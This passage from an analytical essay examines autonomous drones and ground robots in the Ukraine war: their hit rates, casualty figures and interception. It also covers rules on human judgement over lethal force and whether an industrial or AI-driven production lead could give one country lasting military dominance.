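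| Coordination | Shared digital maps of the battlefield | Small swarms | Giving each machine its task |

Navigation is the most automated of the six. On long flights, an onboard computer works out the drone's position by comparing the camera's view with stored images of the terrain. But people do a lot of work before take-off. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, told CSIS that he receives a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission, and he and his colleagues still fly most of the final approach by hand.

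Software also takes over some of the searching. The company Griselda has a program that transcribes and analyses intercepted Russian messages, and its founder claims the program removes 99% of the human labour. Recognition software on drones can now pick out a target about a kilometre away in combat, compared with 300 metres for earlier versions.

Of the automated functions, the final approach has attracted the most attention. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. Dozens of military units use its self-guiding drone. A pilot flew the drone towards a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, locked onto it and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car by itself. The software takes over for the last 500 metres, which take 18 seconds at 100 km/h. The pilot still finds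 the target and chooses to attack it.

Russia's V2U may be an exception. According to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), Ukrainian analysts found a small computer for AI software in the wreckage of these drones, and versions from late 2025 had no equipment for communicating with an operator. This is good evidence that the V2U can fly and attack without an operator, but weaker evidence about how it chooses its targets, since analysts can't tell from wreckage how narrowly the crew defined the target before launch.

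People and software can also share the targeting decision. In July 2026, Russian operators chose a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as the target area, and a drone's software picked the exact point to hit. The strike killed three civilians. Salon treats this as a limited form of autonomous targeting, but the human operators made the choice that put civilians in danger.

Coordination is less advanced than every other function except the decision to strike. In December 2024, dozens of Ukrainian ground vehicles and FPV drones attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without any infantry, but people steered all of them remotely. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a later success of this kind and includes a training-ground photograph of a soldier holding a remote controller. CSIS found that true swarms, whose members would share information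 and adapt to each other, had only been tried in small experiments.

### Why jamming and a lack of pilots create demand

A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link. The enemy can jam the link by drowning out its signal with a stronger one, and hills or buildings can block it. Ukraine's jammers also interfere with its own drones, according to the commander of its Unmanned Systems Forces. The link is most likely to fail near the target, because armies put jammers around their most valuable equipment. A drone that has locked onto its target no longer needs the link.

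Even a working link between drone and pilot can be slow, with CSIS reporting delays of two to three seconds. A truck moving at 36 km/h covers 20 to 30 metres in that time, so the pilot is aiming at a place the truck has already left. Software on the drone avoids this delay because it reacts to the current picture.

Good pilots are scarce too. An FPV drone doesn't stabilise itself as a consumer drone does, so flying one well takes many hours of practice, and pilots have to fly when they are tired and under threat. Soldiers can learn to use the automated functions in half an hour to a day. Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia, so it gains a lot if more of them can fly effectively.

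Autonomous guidance at the end of a flight saves some labour because fewer flights are wasted, but each drone still needs a pilot for most of its flight. Connecting the drone to its pilot with a thin optical fibre is another solution to jamming, since radio jammers can't affect the fibre. The fibre limits where the drone can go, but it weakens the case for autonomy by keeping the pilot in control to the end.

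### Hit rates with and without final guidance

According to the best-known estimate, from CSIS, automated guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. The study also gives separate rates for ordinary missions and for highly skilled pilots, which change the comparison. The last column of the table is calculated by division.

| Type of mission | Claimed success rate | Drones needed per success |
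|---|---|---|
| Most small, cheap FPV drones | 10–15% | 7 to 10 |
| FPV drones with highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2 to 3 |
| Drones with automated final guidance | 70–80% | 1.3 to 1.4 |

Guidance therefore multiplies an average pilot's successes by about five to eight but an excellent pilot's by only 1.4 to 2.7. Its main effect is to let average pilots do better than the best pilots can without it.

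These rates come from interviews with soldiers who use the drones and companies that sell them, not from a trial in which the same pilots flew with and without guidance. Units may also save their better drones for clear weather and easy targets, which would inflate the difference. A strike counted as a success may only damage the tank, because the software usually gets the drone to the tank but can't reliably hit its weakest point.

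The purchasing figures give another reason for caution. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built or ordered that year. Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). This seems unlikely to increase killing power twelvefold, as Breaking Defense expected. If half of the drones became three or four times as likely to hit, the average drone would hit 2 to 2.5 times as often. A twelvefold increase would also require buying about five times as many drones.

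Progress seems to have fallen well short of that aim. In September 2026, Salon noted that nobody has reliable counts of drones with AI functions, but that reports suggest they are a small percentage of the drones used so far. Price can't be the main obstacle, since The Fourth Law's guidance module costs only $50 to $100. If such a cheap part made drones several times as effective, it would probably be on nearly every drone by now. Chinese restrictions on selling electronics to Ukraine may have limited the supply, and fitting the modules to many different drones takes time. But the slow uptake also makes it more likely that the modules help less in ordinary use than their makers claim.

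### Drones' share of Russian losses

Ukrainian officials attribute most Russian casualties to drones. The Defence Ministry counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or severely wounded by drones between January and late October 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). Ukraine's military attributed 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian losses in September, or 71%, to drones.

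These numbers are better supported than most wartime claims, because units upload a video of each hit and a government body, Brave1, checks it. But units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for equipment, so they have a reason to present doubtful cases as casualties. Brave1's job is to promote military technology, and it also runs the marketplace where units spend the points. A video can show that a drone exploded next to a soldier without showing how badly it hurt him, and two units may film the same man.

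ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives the same total, but ArmyInform is a Ukrainian military news agency, so its report doesn't make the figure more certain. Oleksiy Melnyk, a former defence official now at the Razumkov Center, a Kyiv think tank, gave a somewhat more independent estimate in May, putting the share at 70 to 80%. But Kyiv Independent's *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says* (2026), which quotes him, warns that nobody can independently verify Ukraine's totals and that Russia publishes no full casualty figures.

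Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, gave a higher figure, saying that drones make over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). This doesn't contradict the 71%, which counts casualties, because a single artillery shell may wound several people. Fedorov was calling for an "Army of Robots" at the time, so he had a reason to choose the larger number.

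Drones probably cause most casualties, even if the estimated share is off by ten percentage points or more. But none of these figures separates self-guided drones from piloted ones, and most drones are still piloted, so the figures are mainly evidence of what cheap remote control can do.

### Interceptor drones and jet-powered attackers

Drones have also become a defence against other drones. In 2025 Ukraine tested interceptors, which ram attacking drones or explode next to them, and in 2026 it used them on a large scale. According to Ukrainian sources cited in *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), interceptors had destroyed over 3,500 Russian drones by May. Russia then switched to faster, jet-powered versions of its Shahed attack drone. It launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine stopped began to fall.

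The table gives the shares of long-range drones that Ukraine's General Staff says its forces stopped. The October figures come from UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). The November figures, which also include cheap decoys, come from UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

| Period | Conventional drones | Jet-powered drones | All |
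|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 89% | 66% | 75% |
| 22–28 November 2026 | 91% | 77% | 83% |

If these figures are right, the share of jets that got through fell by about a third, from 34% to 23%, though one week's improvement may not last. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, counts 255 jets and about 70 other drones that got through in the November week. Jets made up less than 60% of the launches but almost 80% of the drones that got through.

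The General Staff has an interest in showing citizens and allies that the defences work. Its percentages also combine interceptor drones with aircraft, missiles, guns and jamming, so they don't measure how well interceptors do by themselves, let alone self-guided ones. There is a strong case for automating this job because a pilot has little time to react to a jet. In 2025, sentry drones that would launch and intercept on their own were only the last stage of The Fourth Law's development plan.

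Closer to the front, the General Staff claims to have shot down 7,225 of the 7,947 Lancet and Molniya attack drones that Russia used in one week, or 91%. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) notes that such a total doesn't show where the attacks took place or what it cost to stop them. The prices it cites help explain why Russia keeps flying these drones. A basic Molniya costs about $1,500, so if one in 11 gets through, each arrival costs Russia about $16,500, still much less than most military vehicles. At the top estimate of $68,000 for a Lancet, each arrival would cost about $750,000. High interception rates are therefore a bigger problem for expensive drones than for cheap ones.

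### Ground vehicles for supply and evacuation

Drones watch the roads near the front, so ordinary trucks and ambulances often can't reach the soldiers there. Ukraine increasingly sends uncrewed ground vehicles instead. They completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). At that rate, the monthly number of missions doubles about every four and a half months.

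The Defence Ministry takes this count from the same points system, which logs successful missions, so it probably leaves out vehicles that never arrived. Other reports suggest there are many of these. CEPA, a think tank that studies European security, describes roads to the city of Kostyantynivka as littered with destroyed ground robots. PoliticsGeo's *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War* describes a badly wounded soldier who lay at his position for 33 days in autumn 2025. The army sent seven robots for him. Mines, drones and gunfire destroyed six, and the seventh, though damaged, brought him back on a 64-kilometre journey. A civilian business would give up a machine that failed this often, but an army may well accept it because the alternative is to risk a crew.

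Ukraine's ground robots mostly do transport work. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes one brigade in which supply and evacuation made up 95% of tasks and combat 2%. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, a colonel in another brigade says robots handle 70% of its frontline logistics. One soldier there reported that a single vehicle made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, or about five hours a trip.

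Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that its Artan unit's robots evacuated 45 soldiers and moved 41 tonnes of supplies in the summer of 2026. London Business News' *The machines taking the bullets* notes that the unit didn't disclose how many vehicles it used or how many trips they made, so outsiders can't work out how often the robots failed.

The largest combined use so far was Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive near Lyman in 2026. RealClearDefense's *Can Robots Bring Maneuver Warfare Back?* (2026) reports that robots completed 15,700 missions and delivered 3,300 tons of cargo, an average of about 210 kg per mission. Heavy drones also carried explosive ground robots behind Russian lines, because many of the robots would not have survived the drive. Human infantry then advanced behind the machines with support from artillery, jamming and air defence, so robots alone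 should not be credited with the ground Ukraine gained.

Officers disagree about how many soldiers such vehicles can replace. Andriy Biletskyi, a leading advocate of these machines whose corps ran the operation, predicted that units with many ground robots could need up to 30% fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026 and eventually up to 80% fewer. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, writes that Ukraine's aim is not to replace soldiers, but Ukrainian officials told CSIS that they do want to take soldiers out of direct combat. The transport figures show progress towards keeping drivers and medics off the roads, which is much easier than holding ground without infantry.

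### Military work that still needs hands

Armies automated flight first, and warehouses automated transport before packing, because moving around takes less precision than handling objects. An attack drone has an even easier task than a warehouse robot because it touches something only once, at the end of its flight. The drone also doesn't have to last for years.

Aerial drones also meet fewer obstacles than ground vehicles, which have to deal with mud, ditches, wreckage and mines. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to give ground vehicles autonomous navigation. Hartman, Philips and Panter say in *Ground Robots Are Arriving on the Front Lines* (2026) that this gap is starting to close, though Hartman works in the industry. Ryan predicted in 2018 that armies would use tens of thousands of robots by mid-century, and he writes in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*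 (2026) that things have moved faster than he expected.

Even a vehicle that could drive itself perfectly would need people to maintain and rearm it. In late 2025, a Ukrainian ground robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for 45 days with no soldiers beside it. According to Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, the robot received maintenance and fresh ammunition every 48 hours, and people operated it remotely throughout.

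Loading ammunition crates at depots could be among the first of these jobs to be automated, because an army can standardise its crates as Amazon standardised its shelves. Repair is harder to automate because battle damage differs each time. A vehicle without robotic arms can't pick up a wounded soldier, so his comrades have to lift him onto it or he has to climb on himself.

In military engineering, ground robots already lay and clear some mines, which mostly requires driving to the right place and releasing or pushing something. They are less suited to building shelters or mending bridges, which involve the same varied handling that robots do badly on civilian building sites.

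Clearing a building of enemy soldiers may be the hardest job for robots. A small drone can fly through a window and send back pictures, but soldiers also open locked doors, move furniture, look for traps, take prisoners and reassure frightened residents. Robots in the household tests above struggled with keys and doors even in good light and without enemy fire. An army that doesn't care about the residents could destroy the building instead, so the need for manual skill depends partly on how much harm an army is willing to do.

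### Decoys, fog and mistaken targets

Autonomy protects a drone from jamming but creates other weaknesses, such as being fooled by decoys. Both armies use inflatable tanks, dummy guns and camouflage. CSIS lists decoys among the main problems for recognition software, but also claims that AI can recognize them better than people can. These claims can both be true for a while, since developers retrain the software on new decoys and the enemy then changes them. The study gives no error rates, so it's impossible to tell who is ahead.

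Small drones also sense their surroundings poorly. They carry cheap cameras and little computing power, and fog, rain, snow and darkness make their images worse. Radar and microphones can help, but they have limits too. An army could put better sensors on each drone, but it could then afford to lose fewer.

When military targets are rare, a larger share of the vehicles that targeting software marks will be civilian. Suppose the software recognises 95% of military trucks and wrongly marks 5% of civilian ones, and an area has 20 civilian trucks for every military one. For each military truck in the area, the software will mark on average 0.95 military trucks and 20 × 0.05 = 1 civilian truck. More than half of the trucks it marks will be civilian, even though it classifies each kind correctly 95% of the time. On a stretch of the front that civilians have left, where almost every vehicle is military,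 the same software would rarely mark a civilian truck.

A pilot who confirms each target can catch some of these errors if the picture is clear and there is time to look. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term. His example is a drone that must fly 200 km alone, develops a fault on the way and endangers civilians or its own side's troops. On long flights, errors have more time to build up and operators lose contact most easily, so the flights that most need autonomy are also the hardest to supervise.

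### American and Chinese programmes

The United States has set large targets for uncrewed systems and has missed at least one. In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. The Pentagon then started Drone Dominance, which aims for tens of thousands of cheap attack drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. The Air Force has planned for about 1,000 uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside its fighters, and the first two designs began flying in 2025.

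Delivery numbers alone don't show whether such drones work in war. The American company Skydio built its X2 drone to US military requirements that dated from the early 2010s, when jamming was not a serious concern. Russian jammers cut off its communications in Ukraine. Skydio's staff told CSIS that they visited the country over 30 times while developing a replacement, which can fly without satellite signals, and that they have shipped about 1,000 drones there.

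China showed uncrewed combat aircraft, ground robots and large underwater drones at a parade in September 2025. It doesn't publish targets and deliveries that outsiders could compare, and the machines on display may be finished weapons or early prototypes. China can clearly build drones in enormous numbers, but its forces haven't fought a recent war that would test how well their software copes with jamming and decoys.

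### Rules on human judgement

American policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 defines them as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and requires them to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That may mean approving each strike, or only deciding where and when to release the weapon. China has supported an international ban, but only on a narrow class of weapons that nobody could stop after launch. Ukraine had no legal definition of autonomous weapons when CSIS did its research, although its operators approved strikes in practice and could override the software. The laws of war apply to every weapon, so commanders must still distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive harm. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, told NPR that a side that insists on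 human decisions will lose to one that lets machines decide in microseconds. His argument is much stronger for shooting down an incoming drone than for attacking a parked truck, where a few seconds rarely matter. Foreign inspectors would find it very hard to check whether an army follows a rule requiring human approval, because a drone that waits for a pilot's approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software.

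## How robot production could shift the military balance

Uncrewed systems make military power depend more on production, because an army that loses thousands of drones a day can keep fighting only if factories replace them. If a country could double its robots and factories every year or two, it might soon build far more weapons than its rivals. Some forecasters think it could then dominate them permanently.

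### From the factory to the front

Machines strengthen an army only if they last long enough to accumulate and there are people to operate them. Suppose an army receives P machines a month and loses a fraction ℓ of its stock each month. The stock stops growing when losses equal deliveries, at

S = P/ℓ.

An army that each month receives 3,000 ground robots and loses 10% of its stock can sustain 30,000. It could sustain 60,000 by doubling production or halving its loss rate. Those 30,000 robots would need 90,000 people if each robot has a crew of three, but only 3,000 if one person can supervise ten robots. Since people still steer most military robots, a country that suddenly built many more would soon run short of operators.

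Attack drones usually fly only once, so production limits how many an army can launch. An army that receives two million FPV drones a year can launch about 5,500 a day. If 10 to 15% of them succeed, as CSIS's interviews suggest for cheap models, the army makes 550 to 820 successful strikes a day. Doubling either the success rate or production would double that number.

### Lanchester's square law

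During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much numbers should matter in a battle where everyone can shoot at everyone else. Suppose side A has A machines, each of which destroys a enemy machines a month, and side B has B machines, each of which destroys b. The losses are then

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, so side A wins if aA² is greater than bB². This is Lanchester's square law. A side outnumbered two to one needs machines that are four times as effective just to draw, and one outnumbered four to one needs them to be 16 times as effective.

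Having more machines helps in two ways, because the larger side fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. If 2,000 machines fight 1,000 equally good ones until the smaller side has none left, the larger side keeps √(2,000² − 1,000²) ≈ 1,732 and loses 268. If its machines instead arrive in two separate groups of 1,000, the first group and the enemy destroy each other. The larger side still wins, with its second group untouched, but it loses 1,000 machines instead of 268.

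The square law fits one-way attack drones less well, because each can destroy only about one target. Twice as many drones will hit about twice as many targets, not four times as many, unless they overwhelm the defences. If a defender can stop 100 drones in an hour and 120 arrive, 20 get through. If 240 arrive, 140 get through, so doubling the attack increases the hits sevenfold.

Factories can reverse the result of a long war. Suppose side A starts with 2,000 machines and builds 100 a month, while side B starts with 1,000 and builds 300. Each machine on either side destroys a tenth of an enemy machine a month. Production simply adds to each equation:

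dA/dt = 100 − 0.1B and dB/dt = 300 − 0.1A.

| Time | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 7 months | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| 12 months | 1,190 | 2,510 |
| 18 months | None left | About 3,800 |

Without production, side A would win in under six months. It would also win if the fighting were more intense. If each machine destroyed half an enemy machine a month, side B would have nothing left after about seven weeks, despite its better factories. Production therefore matters most in long wars, because the outcome of a short war depends mainly on what each side has at the start.

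Real battles don't follow the law closely. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), Lucas and Turkes compared the square law and other basic versions of the equations with daily losses in two large battles of the Second World War. None fitted well, and none did consistently better than the others. The equations assume that effectiveness stays constant, but armies hide, retreat, run out of fuel and change tactics. The equations help show why numbers can matter so much, but they can't predict who would win a particular war.

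### Precise mass and its critics

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that war has entered an era of "precise mass". *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) defines this as the "high-volume use of low-cost, increasingly autonomous systems with high-accuracy guidance". Armies used to choose between many inaccurate weapons and a few accurate ones. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are We Ready?*, Horowitz says that autonomy, commercial manufacturing and the spread of guidance technology now let almost any country, and some militant groups, field many accurate weapons.

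Horowitz's main example is the cost of defence. For almost two years, the Houthis in Yemen fired drones costing perhaps $20,000 to $50,000 at ships in the Red Sea, and the US Navy shot them down with $2 million missiles. Iran's 2026 war with the United States and Israel involved far more drones. Zakaria reports in *Iran and the new arithmetic of war* that the United Arab Emirates detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles in eight days. Firing one $2 million missile at each of those drones would have cost $2.8 billion, while at Horowitz's prices the drones cost $28 million to $71 million. Cheap interceptors like Ukraine's narrow this gap, but a defender then needs factories that can make them as fast as the enemy makes drones.

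The best-known sceptics stress how quickly armies adapt. In *Back in the Trenches* (2023), Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued that the war in Ukraine was an evolution rather than a revolution. Tank losses were heavy, but no worse than in the world wars, and the success of attacks still depended largely on how well troops used cover, spread out and coordinated with artillery. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion from the fighting in Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh. It describes air warfare as a long contest between hiding and finding, in which drones are vulnerable to air defences and jamming, and armies with the skill and money to combine many systems keep their advantage.

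Both works appeared before drones caused most of the casualties in Ukraine, and Calcara and colleagues mainly studied drones larger than today's first-person-view (FPV) models. Drones clearly matter more now than either work suggested. But attackers and defenders have kept adapting to each other. Drone users have responded to jamming with fibre-optic cables and to interceptors with jet-powered drones.

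*Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that Western countries put too much faith in machines replacing large numbers of soldiers. It predicts that wars between machines would be easier to start, harder to end and just as bad for civilians. The war in Ukraine supports the first claim, since Ukraine's army still needs infantry to hold ground however many drones it has.

Horowitz and Biddle disagree less than their slogans suggest. Horowitz avoids the word "revolutionary", partly because the earlier debate about a "revolution in military affairs" got stuck on how to define it. According to *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* (2025), strategists in the 1990s took the quick victory over Iraq in 1991 as proof of that revolution. Horowitz also agrees that organisation decides who benefits from new technology. The Prussians hadn't invented the railways, rifles and telegraphs they used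 to defeat France in 1870, but they had worked out how to use them. Horowitz is mostly describing who can now strike accurately and at what cost, while Biddle is asking whether armies can break through and take ground. Drones could transform accurate strikes without much changing armies' ability to take ground.

The enemy's ability to adapt also limits what extra production can achieve. If the enemy spreads out and hides, the first thousand drones will find the easiest targets and later drones will find fewer targets. A country with four times as many drones would then do less than four times the damage, and much less than the square law implies.

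### Chinese and American capacity

China already has a large lead in making what a war of attrition would use up. The table combines figures from earlier sections with official American estimates of naval strength. The size of the Chinese fleet comes from the Pentagon's 2024 report on China's armed forces, and the shipyard figures come from a US Office of Naval Intelligence briefing slide that circulated in 2023.

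| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Warships and submarines, 2024 | Over 370 | About 296 |
| Shipyard capacity, gross tons | About 23 million | Under 100,000 |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | Almost 38,500 |
| Share of humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | Over 97% | Under 3% |
| Share of sintered magnet production, 2024 | 94% | Under 6% |

The shipyard figures imply a Chinese advantage of more than 230 to 1, but they mostly describe cargo ships. A yard that builds tankers can't immediately build submarines, and American warships are larger on average and carry more missiles. Still, China's yards have docks, cranes and welders that could repair damaged warships or build simple uncrewed vessels. CSIS estimated in 2025 that one Chinese state-owned shipbuilder launched more commercial tonnage in 2024 than the whole American industry had since 1945.

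Under the square law, a fleet of 296 would need ships about 1.6 times as effective as those in a fleet of 370 to match it. If only half of the American ships could reach the western Pacific in time, each would need to be more than six times as effective. This comparison is crude because it counts a small patrol ship the same as an aircraft carrier and leaves out allies such as Japan and South Korea, which also have large shipbuilding industries.

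Drone output is harder to compare, since China doesn't publish its military production. One Chinese company, DJI, makes most of the world's small commercial drones, while the Pentagon hopes to have hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones by 2027. American drone makers also depend on motors, batteries and magnets from China, which already restricts exports for American military use. Those supplies would probably stop in a war with China, so the United States would have to expand its component factories before it could build many more drones.

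China may not be able to use all this capacity for war. Its factories import oil and ore by sea, and an enemy could attack the ships. The United States also leads in areas where quality matters more, and Horowitz singles out undersea warfare. But he describes China as the most severe military challenge to the United States in his lifetime, partly because it is developing every kind of military capability at once.

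### What a two-year lead is worth

Long-run forecasts go much further than these comparisons. Binder writes that an automated economy "would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon", and that if such an economy doubles yearly, a two-year head start means four times the production. Forethought similarly expects that a leader in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage if the industrial explosion is fast.

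The arithmetic is right on its own assumptions. If a country starts L years before an equally large rival and both economies double every D years, its output is larger by a factor of

2^(L/D).

With a two-year lead and a one-year doubling time, that factor is 2² = 4, but it depends heavily on the doubling time. With construction delays and ordinary consumption, Binder's figures give a doubling time of about 2.2 years, which reduces the factor to 1.9. If solar power lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 years, the factor is 1.5. The advantage is even smaller at the beginning, because an economy needs several years to reorganise before it can grow at full speed. If the first doubling takes just over four years, a country that starts two years early will have at most about 1.4 times its rival's output when the rival begins.

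Armies also fight with the weapons they have accumulated, rather than with a year's output. Suppose two equal countries each put the same share of output into weapons. The leader's output starts doubling every year, while the follower's stays flat for two years and then starts doubling every year too. The table shows how many times as much the leader has as the follower, ignoring losses.

| Years since the leader began | Yearly output | Weapons, if both start with none | Weapons, if both start with ten years' worth |
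|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4× | 2.2× | 1.2× |
| 4 | 4× | 3.4× | 1.9× |
| 6 | 4× | 3.8× | 3.0× |

If both countries start with large arsenals, a fourfold lead in output takes several years to become even a threefold lead in weapons. A long war, or new weapons that made the old ones useless, would shorten that delay. The leader could also put a larger share of its output into weapons, but then it would have less to invest in growth.

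In their conversation, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the idea that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, which they consider enough for military dominance. Thirty years matches the time that economies have recently taken to double. An army with today's weapons would have a great advantage over a similar one with weapons from 30 years ago.

Output can double without any new technology, which weakens the claim that a larger economy means weapons decades ahead. Binder's one-year doubling comes from building more of the factories that exist today, so a country four times as productive would have four times as many of today's drones rather than the drones of 2086. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, or three doublings, but American weapons are not 90 years ahead. The claim is more convincing if AI also speeds up research, as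 Davidson and MacAskill expect, and the extra factories let researchers build and test new designs sooner. In that case, most of the country's advantage would come from faster research, and the GDP ratio would be only a rough indicator of it.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Dominance might not require a war. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a country could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" purely by growing faster than everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

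When all economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a lead widens by itself. Forethought illustrates this with

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k sets how strongly growth accelerates. Take two economies with outputs of 2 and 1, and let k be 0.05. After five years, they produce 4 and 1.33, so the larger one is three times the size of the smaller. After nine years, it produces 20 against 1.82 and is eleven times as large. The formula breaks down soon afterwards, when it gives infinite output, but it shows how a modest lead could become overwhelming.

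Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or alliance would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought thinks this is possible, since a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would take the American share to about 70%, and the United States and its allies together already have more than half. Breaking off trade would be expensive, because no country can make every part of a chip by itself, but a leader might accept a few years of slower growth in return for lasting dominance.

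Forethought gives more weight to the spread of technology. Rivals can copy a robot by taking one apart, train their own AI on a foreign model's answers, or steal designs. Companies in the leading country also want to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would be most valuable if it could also direct workers abroad, such as those in German factories. Many of the new robots would then be built in Germany. Forethought concludes that a country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, most plausibly by an alliance that extended today's export controls on chips.

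A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that spying and copying happen at human speed, so if a leader made progress 100 times faster than normal, its rivals wouldn't learn its secrets 100 times faster. This is a good argument against relying on technology spreading to rivals if research becomes that fast. It matters much less for an industrial lead with a doubling time of a year or two, because rivals would have years to copy the machines.

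*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for RAND, simulated the competition between a leader and a follower thousands of times. In its model, better AI leads to wider use, wider use improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. The follower tended to catch up in about 20% of the simulations. The leader had 100 times the follower's income within 20 years in 39 to 62% of them, depending on how long the first lead lasted and how quickly capital adjusted.

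These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, and he makes clear that they aren't probabilities. One number in the model determines whether a technology lead shrinks or widens on its own, and he drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of the draws were therefore positive, so most simulations assumed from the start that a lead would widen on its own.

Sytsma's results are more useful for comparing how a lead might grow. Among the simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% involved AI improving itself, and only 4% came from a loop in which income is spent on hardware that raises income further. This loop is closer to an industrial lead, and it took longer and was easier to stop. Sytsma tested a strong package of measures against the leader, including hardware restrictions, starting once the leader was five times as rich. The package prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of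 the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of those with it. If these results are roughly right, robots and factories alone are unlikely to give a country permanent dominance while its rivals are free to respond.

### Nuclear weapons and early reactions

Forethought deliberately leaves out the possibility that countries would use force to stop a rival from pulling ahead, and Sytsma leaves out alliances. Both matter a lot for the claim about the military balance.

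Nuclear weapons are the strongest limit on what a conventional lead can achieve, because even four times as many tanks or attack drones would not help stop warheads after launch. Suppose a weaker state could still launch 200 warheads after being attacked. A defence that stopped 95% of them would let ten through, enough to destroy several large cities. To have even a 50% chance of stopping all 200, it would need about a 99.7% chance of stopping each one.

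An industrial lead could still erode deterrence if the leader built the right machines. Large numbers of underwater drones might track missile submarines, and a country with enormous factories could build far more interceptors. Cheap drones already threaten some nuclear forces on land. In *Ungentlemanly Robots*, which discusses Israel's 2025 attack on Iran, Jensen warns that drones launched from inside a country leave it without a safe interior. He also warns that using them against nuclear targets lets attackers gamble at low cost. But a threatened state could move its weapons, hide them better or build more, and it needs only a few of them to survive. Deterrence works best against invasion or the threat of destruction. It is less likely to stop a richer state from winning a distant war, cutting off trade or buying influence.

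Rivals would have time to react because an industrial explosion is slow to start and hard to conceal. Factories, mines and power stations are visible on satellite images for years before they give a country overwhelming force. A rival might respond by buying or stealing the technology, forming an alliance, restricting exports of key parts or expanding its nuclear arsenal. It might also attack. ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, an interview with Horowitz and the Economist's defence editor Shashank Joshi, discusses whether developing AGI would make a pre-emptive strike on the United States more likely. A rival that expected to be helpless in five years would have a reason to act while it was still strong, and the leader would struggle to convince it that it wouldn't be attacked later.

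Factories are obvious targets for such an attack. War on the Rocks' *The Arsenal as the Battlefield* describes two answers to precise mass, which are to produce more oneself and to destroy the enemy's production. The United States made destroying production an explicit aim of its 2026 war against Iran, and US Central Command claimed to be on the way to eliminating Iran's military manufacturing entirely. JINSA's *What the Iran War Shows About the Future of Warfighting* says that even a few drone strikes on energy sites can be very costly, and recommends burying pipelines and hardening important sites in peacetime.

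A fast-growing economy could recover quickly from an attack. If it doubles every year, losing half its output sets it back one year, and a rival would have to destroy three-quarters to cancel a two-year lead. But these figures assume the damage is spread evenly. An attacker would aim at chip plants, transformers and gearbox factories, because losing them could stop many other factories. Robots might rebuild them faster than people could, as long as the equipment to make the missing parts survived.

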